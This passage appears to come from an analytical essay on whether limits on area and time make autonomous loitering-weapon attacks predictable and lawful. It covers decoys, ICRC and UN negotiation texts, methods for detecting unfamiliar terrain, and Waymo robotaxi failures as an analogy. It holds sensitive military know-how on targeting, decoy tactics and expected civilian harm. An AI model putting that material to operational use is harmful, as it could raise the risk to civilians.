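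The Aviationist's *Ukrainian FPV Drone Strike Hits Russia's Rare and Vital A-50U* (2025) compared the video with earlier images and found that the domes and the tyres on the aircraft had moved. That suggests somebody had been working around the aircraft, but it doesn't show that they could fly. The Aviationist's *Image Shows Russia Fielded a New A-50U Airborne Early Warning Aircraft* (2026) counted one A-50 from the raid as a loss. Ukrainian intelligence may have known more than outside analysts. A recognizer that judged only by shape could not have told a working A-50 from one kept for spare parts, and even a derelict one had some military value.

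### Why no boundary can hold the mix

These cases support an argument about boundaries in general:

1. A maker measures a recognizer's overall error rates on a particular mix of real and false targets.
2. Inside an area that the enemy occupies, the enemy can change that mix by adding decoys, moving real targets out, or both.
3. A boundary limits where and when the weapon attacks, and puts no limit on what the enemy places inside it.
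4. So a boundary alone cannot keep the mix as it was in the trials.

A staff that has the maker's error rate for each type of object, including decoys, can recalculate the overall rate for a different mix. But it needs to know how many decoys there are, which the enemy is trying to hide, and an unfamiliar type of decoy may have an error rate that nobody has measured. Rosario's advice to guess high about false-target density is harder to follow against an opponent, because the density is limited only by how many decoys the enemy can supply. The law may well oblige a commander to foresee deception, but a commander can foresee it without knowing how many decoys the enemy can supply.

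The argument depends mostly on the enemy having access to the area. A commander who has held an engagement area for days, with observers watching it, can largely prevent anyone from setting up decoys there. If the enemy has no decoys or doesn't expect an attack, the mix of objects in the area may also stay close to the mix in the trials, but only by luck.

### Shorter searches

A commander could reply that an enemy who needs days to adapt cannot respond to a search that lasts an hour. There is some evidence for this, since the Serbs took a few days to adjust to new tactics and moving the three Tu-142s took about three weeks. If the staff picks an unexpected area from recent images and the weapon searches it at once, the enemy has little time to prepare.

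However, the enemy can prepare in advance where the choice of area is easy to guess. An air base stays in the same place for decades, and a retreating army can use only a limited number of bridges. If a staff opens the same kill box every afternoon, the enemy can prepare there each morning, however short each search is.

Old information gives the enemy time as well. Haun found that intelligence more than six hours old was unlikely to lead to a successful strike. The enemy can react from the moment of the sighting, so even a ten-minute search gives it a whole day if the search is based on yesterday's photograph. Leaving the area can also be much quicker than setting up decoys. A vehicle in the middle of the 10 km by 10 km area can leave it in ten minutes at 30 km/h.

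### What an attack on a decoy costs

Haun defends attacking decoys on the grounds that, when targets are rare and bombs plentiful, wasting some bombs is better than letting real targets escape. From medium altitude, pilots could seldom tell decoys from real vehicles, so they often attacked whatever they found. If the object disappeared when they hit it, it had probably been a decoy.

The arithmetic partly supports this, even from the civilians' point of view. In the running example, a single loitering weapon hits a civilian vehicle 18% of the time. With ten decoys in the area, that falls to 7%, because the weapon usually meets a decoy first. But its chance of hitting an armoured vehicle also drops, from 82% to 31%. A commander who wants an expected 4.5 attacks on armoured vehicles therefore needs about 14 or 15 weapons instead of five or six, and the expected number of attacks on civilian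 vehicles returns to one. Haun warns that wasting weapons on decoys may matter more in future wars, because air forces now depend on a limited number of costly guided weapons.

The defence fails if the decoys are near people. If the enemy puts the ten decoys in a village where, on average, two people are within 20 m of each, nine attacks on decoys endanger 18 people and destroy nothing of military value. Russia has based some A-50s at civilian airports and moves them often to make them harder to target, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Bases A-50U Aircraft at Civilian Airports*. If Russia also put decoys at those airports, an attack on a decoy could kill passengers.

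### Checking just before launch

Reconnaissance shortly before the search can expose many decoys. Africk found Russia's painted aircraft easy to spot in sharp satellite images and suggested that they were meant for drones with basic cameras. The British Ministry of Defence observed in an update that Russian helicopters kept landing on the painted fighters, as The Aviationist's *Russian Helicopters Land On Painted Decoy Fighter Silhouettes Undermining Deception Attempt* (2024) reports. A carefully drawn boundary works well against painted aircraft because they can't move, and a staff that has found one can exclude that spot from the search area.

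A fresh look can protect civilians too. On 8 April 1999, a radar aircraft reported a convoy of 50 vehicles west of Pristina, and Haun flew over and saw that it was a refugee convoy. Soon afterwards, a Predator found armoured vehicles nearby. Haun identified one as a self-propelled gun and destroyed it, and villagers confirmed this 11 years later. In both cases, a person looked at the vehicles minutes before deciding whether to attack.

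To judge whether a target is worth attacking, a staff may need a long series of images as well as a recent one. At Taganrog, a photograph from late May 2026 would have shown Tu-142s that had recently moved, some of them closer to the main workshop, as if they were going back into service. Images from earlier years showed that they had been in storage all along.

No image helps much when soldiers hide the signs that they are soldiers. In Kosovo, Serbian troops took civilian cars and drove them from village to village to expel the inhabitants, and NATO's rules barred its pilots from attacking such cars. A commander who programmed an autonomous weapon to ignore cars would let those troops go on unharmed, but if the commander included cars in the target profile, the weapon could attack families fleeing the troops.

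## The argument that limits on area and time make an autonomous attack predictable

The law of war requires a commander to judge whether an attack is lawful before launching it. A pilot about to attack a tank can look at the tank and the street around it. A commander who launches the loitering weapon has to make the same judgement without knowing which vehicle it will attack, or exactly where and when. Limits on area and time are a common answer to this problem, and the reasoning behind them runs roughly as follows:

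1. The commander can find out what conditions hold in the area when the weapon starts to search.
2. Those conditions will last until the search ends.
3. The maker's tests show how the recognizer behaves under those conditions.
4. The commander can therefore foresee every attack the weapon might make well enough to judge whether it would be lawful.

A smaller area is easier to learn about, and conditions have less time to change during a shorter search. But neither limit changes the conditions in which the maker tested the target recognizer.

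### What the law asks a commander to foresee

In its position paper of December 2025, the ICRC argues that all the legal judgements about an autonomous weapon's strikes must be made when a person activates it, because nobody makes a further decision about a particular target afterwards. In its view, commanders must ensure that every possible strike, whatever triggers it, will comply with the law "throughout the entire area and during the whole period" in which the weapon is active. They must also allow for all relevant changes they can reasonably foresee.

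Lawyers disagree about when such an attack begins. The whole hour's search could be a single attack, or an attack could begin only when the sensors find something. The ICRC counts each engagement as a separate attack that began at activation, because that is the last moment when a human can assess it. It points out that the treaty rules on mines work similarly, since several duties that normally apply to attacks take effect when soldiers lay the mine.

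No real weapon could meet this standard if it were taken literally. A recognizer might attack any given civilian vehicle it encounters, whether its false-attack rate is 1% or 0.001%. Elsewhere in the paper, the ICRC asks only that users be able to predict a weapon's effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty". It gives no figure, and most disputes about particular orders would probably be about what counts as reasonable.

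### Who relies on area and time, and what they add

The ICRC treats limits on area and time as only part of what a treaty should require. It also wants restrictions on the types of target, the number of attacks and the situations of use, and it lists the absence of civilians and civilian objects as a separate limit.

It had drawn a similar distinction five years earlier in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The report grouped limits on targets, area and time under how people use the weapon. It put keeping civilians out under control of the environment, and supervision by an operator under a third heading. A 2021 SIPRI study by Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac examines what the law already requires and treats the meaning of "attack" as one of the unsettled points.

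Article 36, the British organisation that popularised the phrase "meaningful human control", considers limits on area and time together with the target profile. Moyes gives the example of a weapon that reacts to engine heat, whose danger depends on whether civilian and military vehicles share the area. A commander who knows the area's boundary but not what inside it fits the profile cannot tell how dangerous the weapon will be.

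William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer who has written widely on weapons law, argues that planners must set the search area and time so that the assessment they make before an attack stays valid until the search is over. His version of the argument gives area and time the largest role of any discussed here. But it is a condition planners have to meet, and if they can't find an area and time that do so, they should not launch the weapon.

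The first edition of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, in 2012, set only a time limit, requiring autonomous weapons to complete their attacks within a timeframe that matched the intentions of the commander and operator. The January 2023 edition added a geographic limit and other relevant environmental and operational constraints. A weapon that cannot stay within these limits must stop, or get new input from its operator before it continues. The directive also requires realistic tests, including against adversaries who adapt.

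In 2023 the United States and several allies, including Britain, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea, proposed draft articles on autonomous weapons at the UN talks in Geneva. The draft would require states to develop these weapons so that people can anticipate and control their effects in attack, through measures including limits on target types, duration, geographical scope and scale. The expert group at those talks adopted much the same list that year. As Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* summarizes it, states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations, and train their operators.

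From 2024 to 2026, the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) negotiated a longer text under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The December 2025 version, *Rolling text* (2025), recorded provisional agreement on the understanding that no part was settled until the whole text was. The table compares that version with the ICRC's proposals of the same month.

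| Subject | ICRC | GGE on LAWS |
|---|---|---|
| Types of target | Only military objectives by nature, such as tanks and warships | Limits on types of target; only "military objects" |
| Area and time | Limits on both | Limits on both, with a "defined perimeter" |
| Number of attacks | A limit | A limit |
| Civilians | Use only where civilians and civilian objects are absent | No requirement that they be absent |
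| Weapons that target people | A ban | No specific ban |
| Stopping the weapon | Supervision and timely deactivation where feasible, otherwise self-destruction or self-neutralization | Timely deactivation, a mechanism such as self-destruction, or both |

None of these documents, including the American directive and the allied draft, relies on area and time limits alone. The 2012 edition of the American directive probably comes closest among states' texts. It included a timeframe but no area, and it also required realistic testing.

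In practice, though, an army could comply with most of the December list and still depend on a boundary. Suppose a commander orders the loitering weapons to attack armoured vehicles in a 10 km by 10 km area for one hour, making no more than six attacks. The order specifies a target type, a geographical scope, a duration and a number of engagements, but it could apply to an empty steppe or a market town.

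The negotiators did include a general safeguard against this, a prohibition on using autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit "in the circumstances of their use". They also wanted states to test the weapons and train their users. But they did not expressly require anyone to compare the ground, weather and traffic inside the perimeter with those in the trials. A hurried commander could therefore set the four limits, skip the comparison that a careful one would make, and believe that the work was done.

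### Finding out about the area

The ICRC says commanders must do everything feasible to get up-to-date information, and must keep collecting it until launch and, where they can, during the attack.

A smaller area makes this easier. If a reconnaissance drone can photograph 50 km² an hour, it needs two hours to cover the loitering weapon's 100 km² area. By the time it finishes, its first pictures are two hours old. An area 5 km by 5 km takes only half an hour, so a commander who launches immediately will have no picture older than that. The commander could also keep the large area and send four drones, which together would cover it in half an hour.

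The advantage depends on somebody actually taking the pictures, and even fresh ones may not distinguish a decoy from a tank.

It is therefore reasonable to expect a defender who has prepared an engagement area and watched it for days to find out what is in it. A force that sets a kill box over enemy territory may be able to learn about the terrain but almost nothing else.

### Whether the conditions last

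Circumstances may change between activation and a strike. The ICRC writes that the likelihood and scale of such changes grow with the size of the area, the length of the operation and "the dynamic nature of the situation".

A simple model shows how much the situation matters. Suppose that changes which would invalidate the commander's assessment occur at random, at a rate of *r* per km² per hour. For an area *A* and a period *T*, the chance that none occurs is

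e^(−*rAT*)

The table gives this chance for two invented places. Such a change happens once per hour in every 1,000 km² on the steppe and in every 10 km² near a town.

| Boundary | Steppe | Near a town |
|---|---|---|
| 100 km² for one hour | 90% | under 0.01% |
| 25 km² for 15 minutes | 99% | 54% |

The tighter boundary helps a great deal near the town, but the assessment is still much more likely to fail there than in the large, hour-long area on the steppe. Change grows with area and time, but even a small area and a short time can allow a lot of change, depending on *r*. The commander has to learn *r* from some source other than the order.

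Real changes also don't follow the formula closely. Fog can cover the whole area at once, and halving the area then gives a commander no protection against it. An enemy who learns where the boundary is may react to it, in which case the commander's order itself raises *r*.

Terrain and daylight will usually last through a single search, but the air may not stay clear and the road may not stay empty. Boothby's condition is useful because it limits the search to the time for which the planner can rely on every part of the assessment. If the planner can rely on the terrain for a month, the light for three hours and the clear air for 40 minutes, the search may last 40 minutes at most. If the assessment also depends on the road staying empty and nobody is watching it, the planner has no basis for setting any search time.

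The legal status of a target can change too. An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage at the time. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that is a lawful target only while an army uses it to carry soldiers to the front. The recognizer would detect the same shape and engine heat an hour later, after the army had returned the vehicle to its owner.

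Tanks, warships and military radars are military objectives by their nature, so their status is much less likely to change between activation and a strike. They are also easier to distinguish from civilian objects. This is the ICRC's main reason for restricting autonomous weapons to such targets. Limits on area and time could not entirely replace that restriction, because the status of other objects can change even during a ten-minute search. For example, a bus carrying soldiers may stop being a military objective once they get out, which can take less than a minute.

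### Whether anyone knows what the recognizer will do

The ICRC compares autonomous weapons with laser-guided bombs. A crew using such a bomb needs to know that a smoke screen can interfere with the laser. Similarly, the user of an autonomous weapon needs to understand how its sensors and software process their inputs, and whether the time of day, the weather or enemy deception could affect the result.

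A vehicle recognizer can go from nearly always correct to mostly wrong when only the ground changes. If the trials did not include woodland by day, a commander may know exactly how much of the area is woodland, and that it will still be there in an hour, but not be able to predict what the weapon will do in it. Reducing the area helps only if the smaller area excludes the woodland.

The ICRC goes further for learned recognizers. It would ban weapons whose functioning and effects a user cannot understand, predict and explain, and it names weapons that incorporate machine learning as likely examples. In its view, using such a weapon would amount to firing blind. It is especially worried about software that keeps learning after activation.

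This may be too strict for a recognizer that its maker has frozen before delivery. Gunners cannot predict where a single shell will land, but they know from firing tables how widely shells scatter, so they can plan without explaining each miss. A maker could likewise measure how often a frozen recognizer attacks trucks over stubble at noon, even if no engineer can explain why it attacked one particular truck. But gunners have an easier task, because distance and wind are easy to measure and their effects on a shell are well understood. With a recognizer, the staff may not know which features of the scene affect what it attacks.

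The ICRC considers this kind of statistical prediction for swarms. It writes that any prediction about a complex swarm would have to rest on probabilities tied to the inputs that people expect from the environment, and it doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects on that basis. A single weapon with one recognizer is a simpler case, but predictions about it also depend on the expected inputs.

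The GGE's December text addresses some of this in provisions other than its limits on area and time. Under these, states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time learning. They should also test weapons, including through realistic simulations of their use. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a July 2026 draft went further, including testing in "realistic and variable operational environments" and requiring that identification, selection and engagement be adequately predictable and reliable. Tests across varied environments would allow a commander to make sound predictions in a wider range of areas.

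### When the commander can foresee the errors

Suppose now that the commander knows everything relevant to the attack, including that nothing will change during the search. In the running example, the weapons sweep 50 of the area's 100 km² in an hour and encounter about 100 civilian vehicles, with a false-attack rate of 1%. The expected result is 4.5 correct attacks and one false one, with a 63% chance of at least one false attack. The attack is as predictable as it could be in the statistical sense.

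By the ICRC's reasoning, the order would probably also be unlawful. The ICRC says, for example, that a commander would be launching an indiscriminate attack by activating a weapon against military vehicles, such as troop carriers, when civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it. Good information doesn't make the order lawful, and a commander who has it can't claim that nobody could have known.

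If the commander wants the chance of a false attack to be no more than about 5%, there are several ways to achieve it.

| Change | Expected false attacks | Chance of at least one | Expected correct attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 63% | 4.5 |
| Search for three minutes | 0.05 | 5% | 0.2 |
| One twentieth of the civilian traffic | 0.05 | 5% | 4.5 |
| False-attack rate of 0.05% | 0.05 | 5% | 4.5 |

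A time limit can protect civilians, but it leaves the weapons little chance of hitting the armoured vehicles, and a commander who orders search after search will restore the original risk. If fewer civilians are present or the recognizer is better, the commander gets the same protection and can still expect to hit the vehicles. This is a practical reason to treat the absence of civilians as a limit in its own right.

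Many military lawyers would apply a more lenient test. Under the law, commanders are judged by what they could reasonably expect when they decided, and they must take feasible precautions, meaning those practically possible in the circumstances. Pilots and gunners also sometimes hit the wrong things, and that does not make all their attacks indiscriminate. On this view, one expected error for every 4.5 correct attacks might still be too many, but one for every 500 could be acceptable. The two sides disagree about how much foreseeable error the law allows, and tighter limits on area and time would not settle that.

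Commanders must also consider proportionality, which forbids attacks that they expect to cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage. How they weigh a strike depends on whether it is part of a larger attack. The ICRC accepts that a force may launch loitering weapons against several radars as part of a larger attack on an air-defence system. When weighing each strike, the commander may then consider its contribution to the whole attack. If the targets are unrelated, the commander must justify each strike by its own military advantage.

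Suppose the 4.5 armoured vehicles are stragglers scattered over the area, and one has stopped beside a queue outside a bakery. The commander can't weigh the harm to the people in the queue against the advantage of destroying all the other vehicles, and a low average number of bystanders across the area doesn't make that strike lawful. To be confident that every strike is lawful, the commander needs some assurance that there are no such queues, or an observer who can stop the weapon.

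The ICRC adds that a technical feature such as a self-deactivation mechanism does not by itself satisfy the duty to take precautions. Choosing an autonomous weapon also does not excuse a commander from a precaution that would have been feasible with another weapon. If a crewed aircraft were available and its pilot could look at the street first, the rules might require the commander to send the aircraft instead.

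### The case for simple boundaries

A defender of area and time limits could accept all of this and still think them the best rules available. Soldiers can state them in one line of an order and remember them when tired. A weapon can check them with a clock and a satellite navigator, but it may be unable to detect that the ground looks different from the ground in its trials. After an attack, investigators can compare the time and place of the strike with the order, without needing the maker's test results, which are likely to be secret.

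States can also agree on limits to duration and geographical scope even if they would never reveal how their recognizers perform in woodland. If armies understand and follow these limits, the limits may protect more people than a better rule that armies misapply.

The most persuasive point is that limits on area and time reduce the harm even when everything else has gone wrong. Suppose the loitering weapons' software fails so badly that they attack every vehicle they meet, and the commander keeps replacing them. They would attack about 100 civilian vehicles in an hour, but only about 17 with a ten-minute limit. This protection doesn't require the staff to know anything about the recognizer, and it applies even to failures that nobody has thought of.

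This is a good reason to require boundaries in every order, but it supports only the claim that an attack can do a limited amount of harm. The argument for predictability needs the stronger claim that the commander knows what the attack will do. A commander can limit what the weapon is able to hit without knowing what it will attack within those limits.

A limit on the number of attacks can set a firmer ceiling than limits on area and time. If the ten-minute search crosses a traffic jam, 17 becomes a serious underestimate, but six weapons with one warhead each can still make only six attacks. The Convention on Cluster Munitions sets a similar limit for the sensor-guided munitions it allows. Each must contain fewer than ten submunitions, and each submunition must be designed to engage a single target object. The ICRC and the GGE both include the number of engagements in their lists.

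Limits on area and time are easy to check, but checking them leaves out the weapon's trials. If a weapon attacks a bus inside its area and before its deadline, investigators can confirm that it stayed within the order's limits, but not that the order kept it to the conditions in which its recognizer was tested. If armies report mainly on what they can check easily, these attacks could look better controlled than they are. This effect is a risk that has not been established, since there seems to be no public study of how such limits influence commanders' judgement.

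### The negotiations in Geneva

The December 2025 text differs from the one governments finally agreed on. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists another version from June 2026, a draft report from 7 July and a revised draft from 3 September. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September.

In its August paper, the ICRC called the July draft a strong and sufficient basis for treaty negotiations, but asked negotiators to restore the restriction to military objectives by nature, which they had removed. It gave the example of a civilian bus that has carried soldiers and then returned to purely civilian use before the strike. It also proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Each time negotiators drop a limit of this kind, the protection of civilians depends more on the remaining limits, including those on area and time, which are poorly suited to protecting the bus.

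Governments described the result differently a week after adopting it, at a meeting to prepare for the convention's review conference. The transcript is in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, called the agreed elements "a monumental result". Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed, but Austria still wanted to use the text as the basis for negotiating a treaty.

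Russia's delegate welcomed the report but saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and wanted each state to decide for itself how humans should control these weapons. In a statement transcribed by the United Nations, Türkiye said that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and should not be read as requiring constant direct control of a weapon. An army that took these positions could use area and time limits alone if it judged that those limits satisfied existing law, though neither statement endorses doing so.

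In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch said the report did not fully reflect the group's progress but gave governments enough to start negotiating. It urged them to adopt a mandate for a legally binding instrument at the review conference in November.

On 21 November 2026, governments at the UN arms conference agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons and gave experts two years to draft a text. They did not decide whether it would be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to American and Russian opposition.

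## Orders that state the conditions themselves

California's early permits for driverless taxis restricted the weather the cars could drive in as well as the streets. When the state's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) first let the company Cruise carry the public with nobody at the wheel, it allowed 30 cars on selected San Francisco streets, from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour. It ruled out heavy rain, heavy fog, heavy smoke, hail, sleet and snow. The limits depended on the cars, not just the city. In February 2022 the CPUC (2022) had let Cruise's rival Waymo run taxis with safety drivers in parts of San Francisco at any hour and at up to 65 miles per hour, though it barred both companies from driving in heavy fog and heavy rain.

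A military order could list conditions in the same way. The list helps only if a person or a system checks each condition and the weapon stops when one is not met. A commander can check some conditions while drawing the boundary. Observers, reconnaissance and the weapon's own software have to check the rest.

### Drawing the boundary from test data

Ecologists often train a model on field samples from a few places and then use it to map a whole continent. Some of that continent will look nothing like the places they sampled. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space*, propose marking the "area of applicability", where the model's error should on average match the error in its tests. They compare places by features such as temperature and rainfall, whatever the distance between them on the ground. The method has five steps:

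1. Divide each feature by its standard deviation over the training data, so that units don't matter.
2. Multiply each feature by a weight for how much the model relies on it.
3. Find the distance from the new place to the nearest training point, measured in these scaled features.
4. Divide that distance by the average distance between pairs of training points. The result is the dissimilarity index.
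5. Exclude the place if its index is above a threshold.

The distance between two places *a* and *b* is

*d*(*a*, *b*) = √( Σⱼ [*w*ⱼ(*a*ⱼ − *b*ⱼ)/*s*ⱼ]² )

where *w*ⱼ is the weight of feature *j* and *s*ⱼ its standard deviation. To set the threshold, Meyer and Pebesma compute the same index for every training point, using the nearest point outside its own test group, and take the value that 95% of the points stay below. The version they published in 2021 uses a different cut-off, the 75th percentile plus one and a half times the interquartile range, according to the software paper *waywiser* (2023).

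Suppose the loitering weapon's maker tested its recognizer at four sites, one for each combination of 5% or 15% tree cover and zero or four buildings per km². The standard deviations are 5 percentage points for tree cover and 2 buildings per km². The maker's tests suggest weights of 4 for trees and 3 for buildings. The distances between pairs of sites are then 6, 6, 8, 8, 10 and 10, which average 8. Every site's nearest neighbour is 6 away, so every site has an index of 6/8, or 0.75, which is the threshold under either rule. The staff can now check each square on the map against this threshold.

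| Square | Tree cover | Buildings per km² | Distance to nearest test site | Index | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasture | 10% | 2 | 5 | 0.63 | inside |
| Orchard | 20% | 0 | 4 | 0.50 | inside |
| Wood | 40% | 0 | 20 | 2.50 | outside |
| Village | 5% | 20 | 24 | 3.00 | outside |

The commander would draw the boundary around the pasture and the orchard. A real maker would need far more than four sites and more than two features. With many features, the method can find untested combinations that an expert looking at the map would probably miss.

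Meyer and Pebesma tried the method on 972 simulated mapping tasks in which they knew the true answer everywhere. Inside the area of applicability, the error on average almost exactly matched the test error, and outside it the error was much larger. In one task, on a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.07 inside and 0.38 outside, compared with 0.08 in the tests. The tasks were easy because the simulated quantity depended entirely on the mapped features. Meyer and Pebesma expect the index to predict errors less well when the quantity also depends on other things.

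The method also depends on how the maker divides the data. In another simulation, Meyer and Pebesma used 500 samples clustered around 50 locations. The error was 0.021 when they split the samples at random and 0.039 when they held out whole clusters. Both figures were roughly right, but the lower error applied to a considerably smaller area. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) found a similar gap in a map of plant species in South America. The model explained 71% of the variation under a random split and 47% under a split that imitated predicting for unsampled regions. A maker who trains and tests a recognizer on images of the same meadow should therefore expect a low error rate that holds in few other places.

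A single isolated test site can make too much terrain count as familiar. If the maker tested once in a pine forest, every similar forest will be close to a training point. *The CAST package* suggests also counting the training points within the threshold, and a staff could require several.

A harder problem is that ecologists' models take mapped features as their inputs, while a recognizer takes images. It may rely on background textures, as in the radar experiments, and a map of tree cover doesn't record those. The staff's map is therefore only a stand-in for what the recognizer responds to, and it leaves out dust and traffic.

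### Permission that lapses

The order can make permission to attack depend on conditions that change during the search. It might allow attacks only while visibility is at least 5 km and the area holds no more than a set number of civilian vehicles. A reconnaissance drone's camera could measure the visibility, and its crew could count the vehicles. The weapon itself can check the time and its position.

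When a condition fails, that information has to reach the weapon. If the commander relies on sending a stop message, a weapon that loses its link will go on searching. It is safer to give the weapon a permission that expires after, say, five minutes unless a new one arrives. If the link fails for any reason, the weapon then stops attacking once its last permission expires.

Suppose dust rises at 14:10 and pushes the false-attack rate to 10%. Under the original one-hour order, the loitering weapons would keep searching in the dust for 50 minutes, meet about 83 civilian vehicles and attack about eight of them. With five-minute permissions, the weapons would meet at most about eight civilian vehicles and make about 0.8 false attacks on average. Any time the observer takes to notice the dust would add to that.

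An enemy can switch the weapons off by jamming the link, and ordinary signal loss can also interrupt them. If each renewal has a 95% chance of arriving, the chance that all eleven arrive in an hour is only 57%. A weapon that ends its mission at the first missed renewal would often waste its flight. One that circles without attacking until the next renewal arrives loses only about 5% of its search time.

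A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed how one event can cause many requests for help from Waymo's taxis and also damage the link for answering them. Fortune (2025) reported that a substation fire on 20 December cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses. The streets were still inside Waymo's service area, but many traffic lights there had gone dark. The taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go.

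Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests for confirmation piled up and the delays added to the congestion. Some cars stopped in the middle of intersections. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut had also knocked out cellular networks. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some stalled taxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if remote staff treat each car separately. Waymo eventually paused the service.

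A crew supervising weapons could face the same backlog. If 20 weapons meet the same dust cloud and an operator needs 30 seconds to review each request, the last weapon waits ten minutes for an answer. The wait is harmless to civilians as long as the weapon holds its fire.

California has since adopted rules that deal with part of this. The DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to describe how its cars identify weather they can't handle and what they do if the communication link fails. The company must also certify that the cars cannot drive themselves outside their operational design domain. If emergency officials declare an area closed, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. The loitering weapon would fly more than 3 km in that time, so an army might want a shorter limit.

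### Checks inside the weapon

A weapon with no link has to rely on its own sensors. Its maker can add a detector that compares what the sensors receive with the data from the trials and blocks an attack if the two differ too much. Some researchers detect unfamiliar input using the basic idea of the dissimilarity index, measuring distances between the internal features that a neural network computes from each input.

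A recognizer's confidence is a poor guide to whether conditions are unfamiliar, which is the problem with the simpler rule of letting the weapon attack only when the recognizer is confident. Meyer and Pebesma's model was a random forest, which averaged the predictions of 500 decision trees. They found that the pattern of disagreement among the trees didn't match the pattern of the model's errors. Beyond the range of the training data, the error can grow while the spread of the trees' predictions stays the same, because all the trees learned from the same data and can be wrong together. The dissimilarity index did better, with a correlation of 0.71 with the true error.

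Detectors that learn what normal images look like can also mistake unfamiliar images for normal ones. In 2018, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues at DeepMind trained several such models on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested them on pictures of house numbers. The models assigned higher probabilities to the house numbers than to the photographs they had trained on, apparently because the house numbers were smoother and simpler. Fog also makes images smoother, so it might cause a weapon's detector to fail in the same way. This is a guess, but a maker could easily test it.

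There seem to be no public figures for how often a detector in a weapon misses unfamiliar scenes or rejects familiar ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 false targets, the weapon attacks 8 of the 800 in tested conditions and 20 of the 200 in untested ones. If a detector blocked attacks in 90% of untested scenes and, by mistake, in 5% of tested ones, the expected number of wrong attacks would fall from 28 to 9.6.

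That figure assumes that the detector's misses are unrelated to the recognizer's mistakes, but they may well be related if both use the same learned features. Both could mistake a tractor under branches for a tank in the open. In the worst case, the 20 untested scenes that the detector lets through are the same 20 in which the recognizer attacks, and the total is 27.6, which is hardly an improvement. A buyer should therefore ask for the error rate of the two together.

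The detector also blocks some correct attacks. If a fifth of the armoured vehicles are in untested conditions, the expected number of correct attacks in an hour falls from 4.5 to about 3.5.

Detecting a problem also does not help if the machine carries on. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, says the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed and drove on. FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars* reports that two flash flood warnings were in effect in the San Antonio area that day.

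As an interim fix, Waymo attached conditions to the boundary. That same day, it added weather-related restrictions and changed its maps to keep the cars off faster roads that were likely to flood. It later recalled all 3,791 vehicles. For a weapon, both the order and the software need to specify what the weapon does when the detector raises an alarm. Normally, it should hold fire.

Commanders have a legal reason not to rely too heavily on the detector. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) recommends that any new rules focus on human obligations and responsibilities rather than technological fixes. A commander who lets the detector judge the conditions is handing part of those obligations to another piece of software.

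### Looking again

A staff can also send a drone back over the area just before launch and at intervals afterwards. If traffic is equally likely to appear at any point in an hour-long search, it will go unnoticed for 30 minutes on average without further checks. Checking every ten minutes cuts the average to five.

If each drone covers 50 km² an hour, the staff would need 12 drones to cover the loitering weapon's area every ten minutes. But the conditions change at different speeds, so the staff might photograph the woods once that morning and have one drone fly up and down the 10 km of road, which takes six minutes each way at 100 km/h.

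Regular snapshots can still miss things that pass quickly. A car at 60 km/h takes ten minutes to cross the 10 km area, so a snapshot every ten minutes will catch nearly every car. If the area is 1 km wide, the car is inside for one minute, and the same schedule catches about one in ten. A commander who shrinks the boundary has to take snapshots more often or watch the road beyond it. Repeated flights also reveal to the enemy which area interests the commander.

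Waymo's trouble with roadworks suggests that keeping up with changes is hard even on familiar roads. The company had driven on California's freeways for years before it began offering the public rides there in November 2025. California also requires companies to update their maps as roads change. Yet on 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a stretch of US Route 101 that was closed for construction, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

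California had already seen corrective measures fail to stop such incidents. It barred Waymo's cars from its freeways from 11 November (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). News came on 30 November that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, partly because of the closed lanes (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

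Advance warning did not entirely solve the problem either. On 18 November, several Waymo cars caused traffic jams on flooded San Francisco streets during a storm, and the company paused its service there (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, according to the incident register The Machine Record (2026, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*).

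### How far the taxi comparison carries

In all these cases the cars were on roads that Waymo had chosen, and the trouble came from unlit traffic signals, water or roadworks. Waymo knows its streets far better than an army knows enemy territory, and city officials want to help it. If a place limit does not keep conditions steady for Waymo, it is even less likely to do so for a commander.

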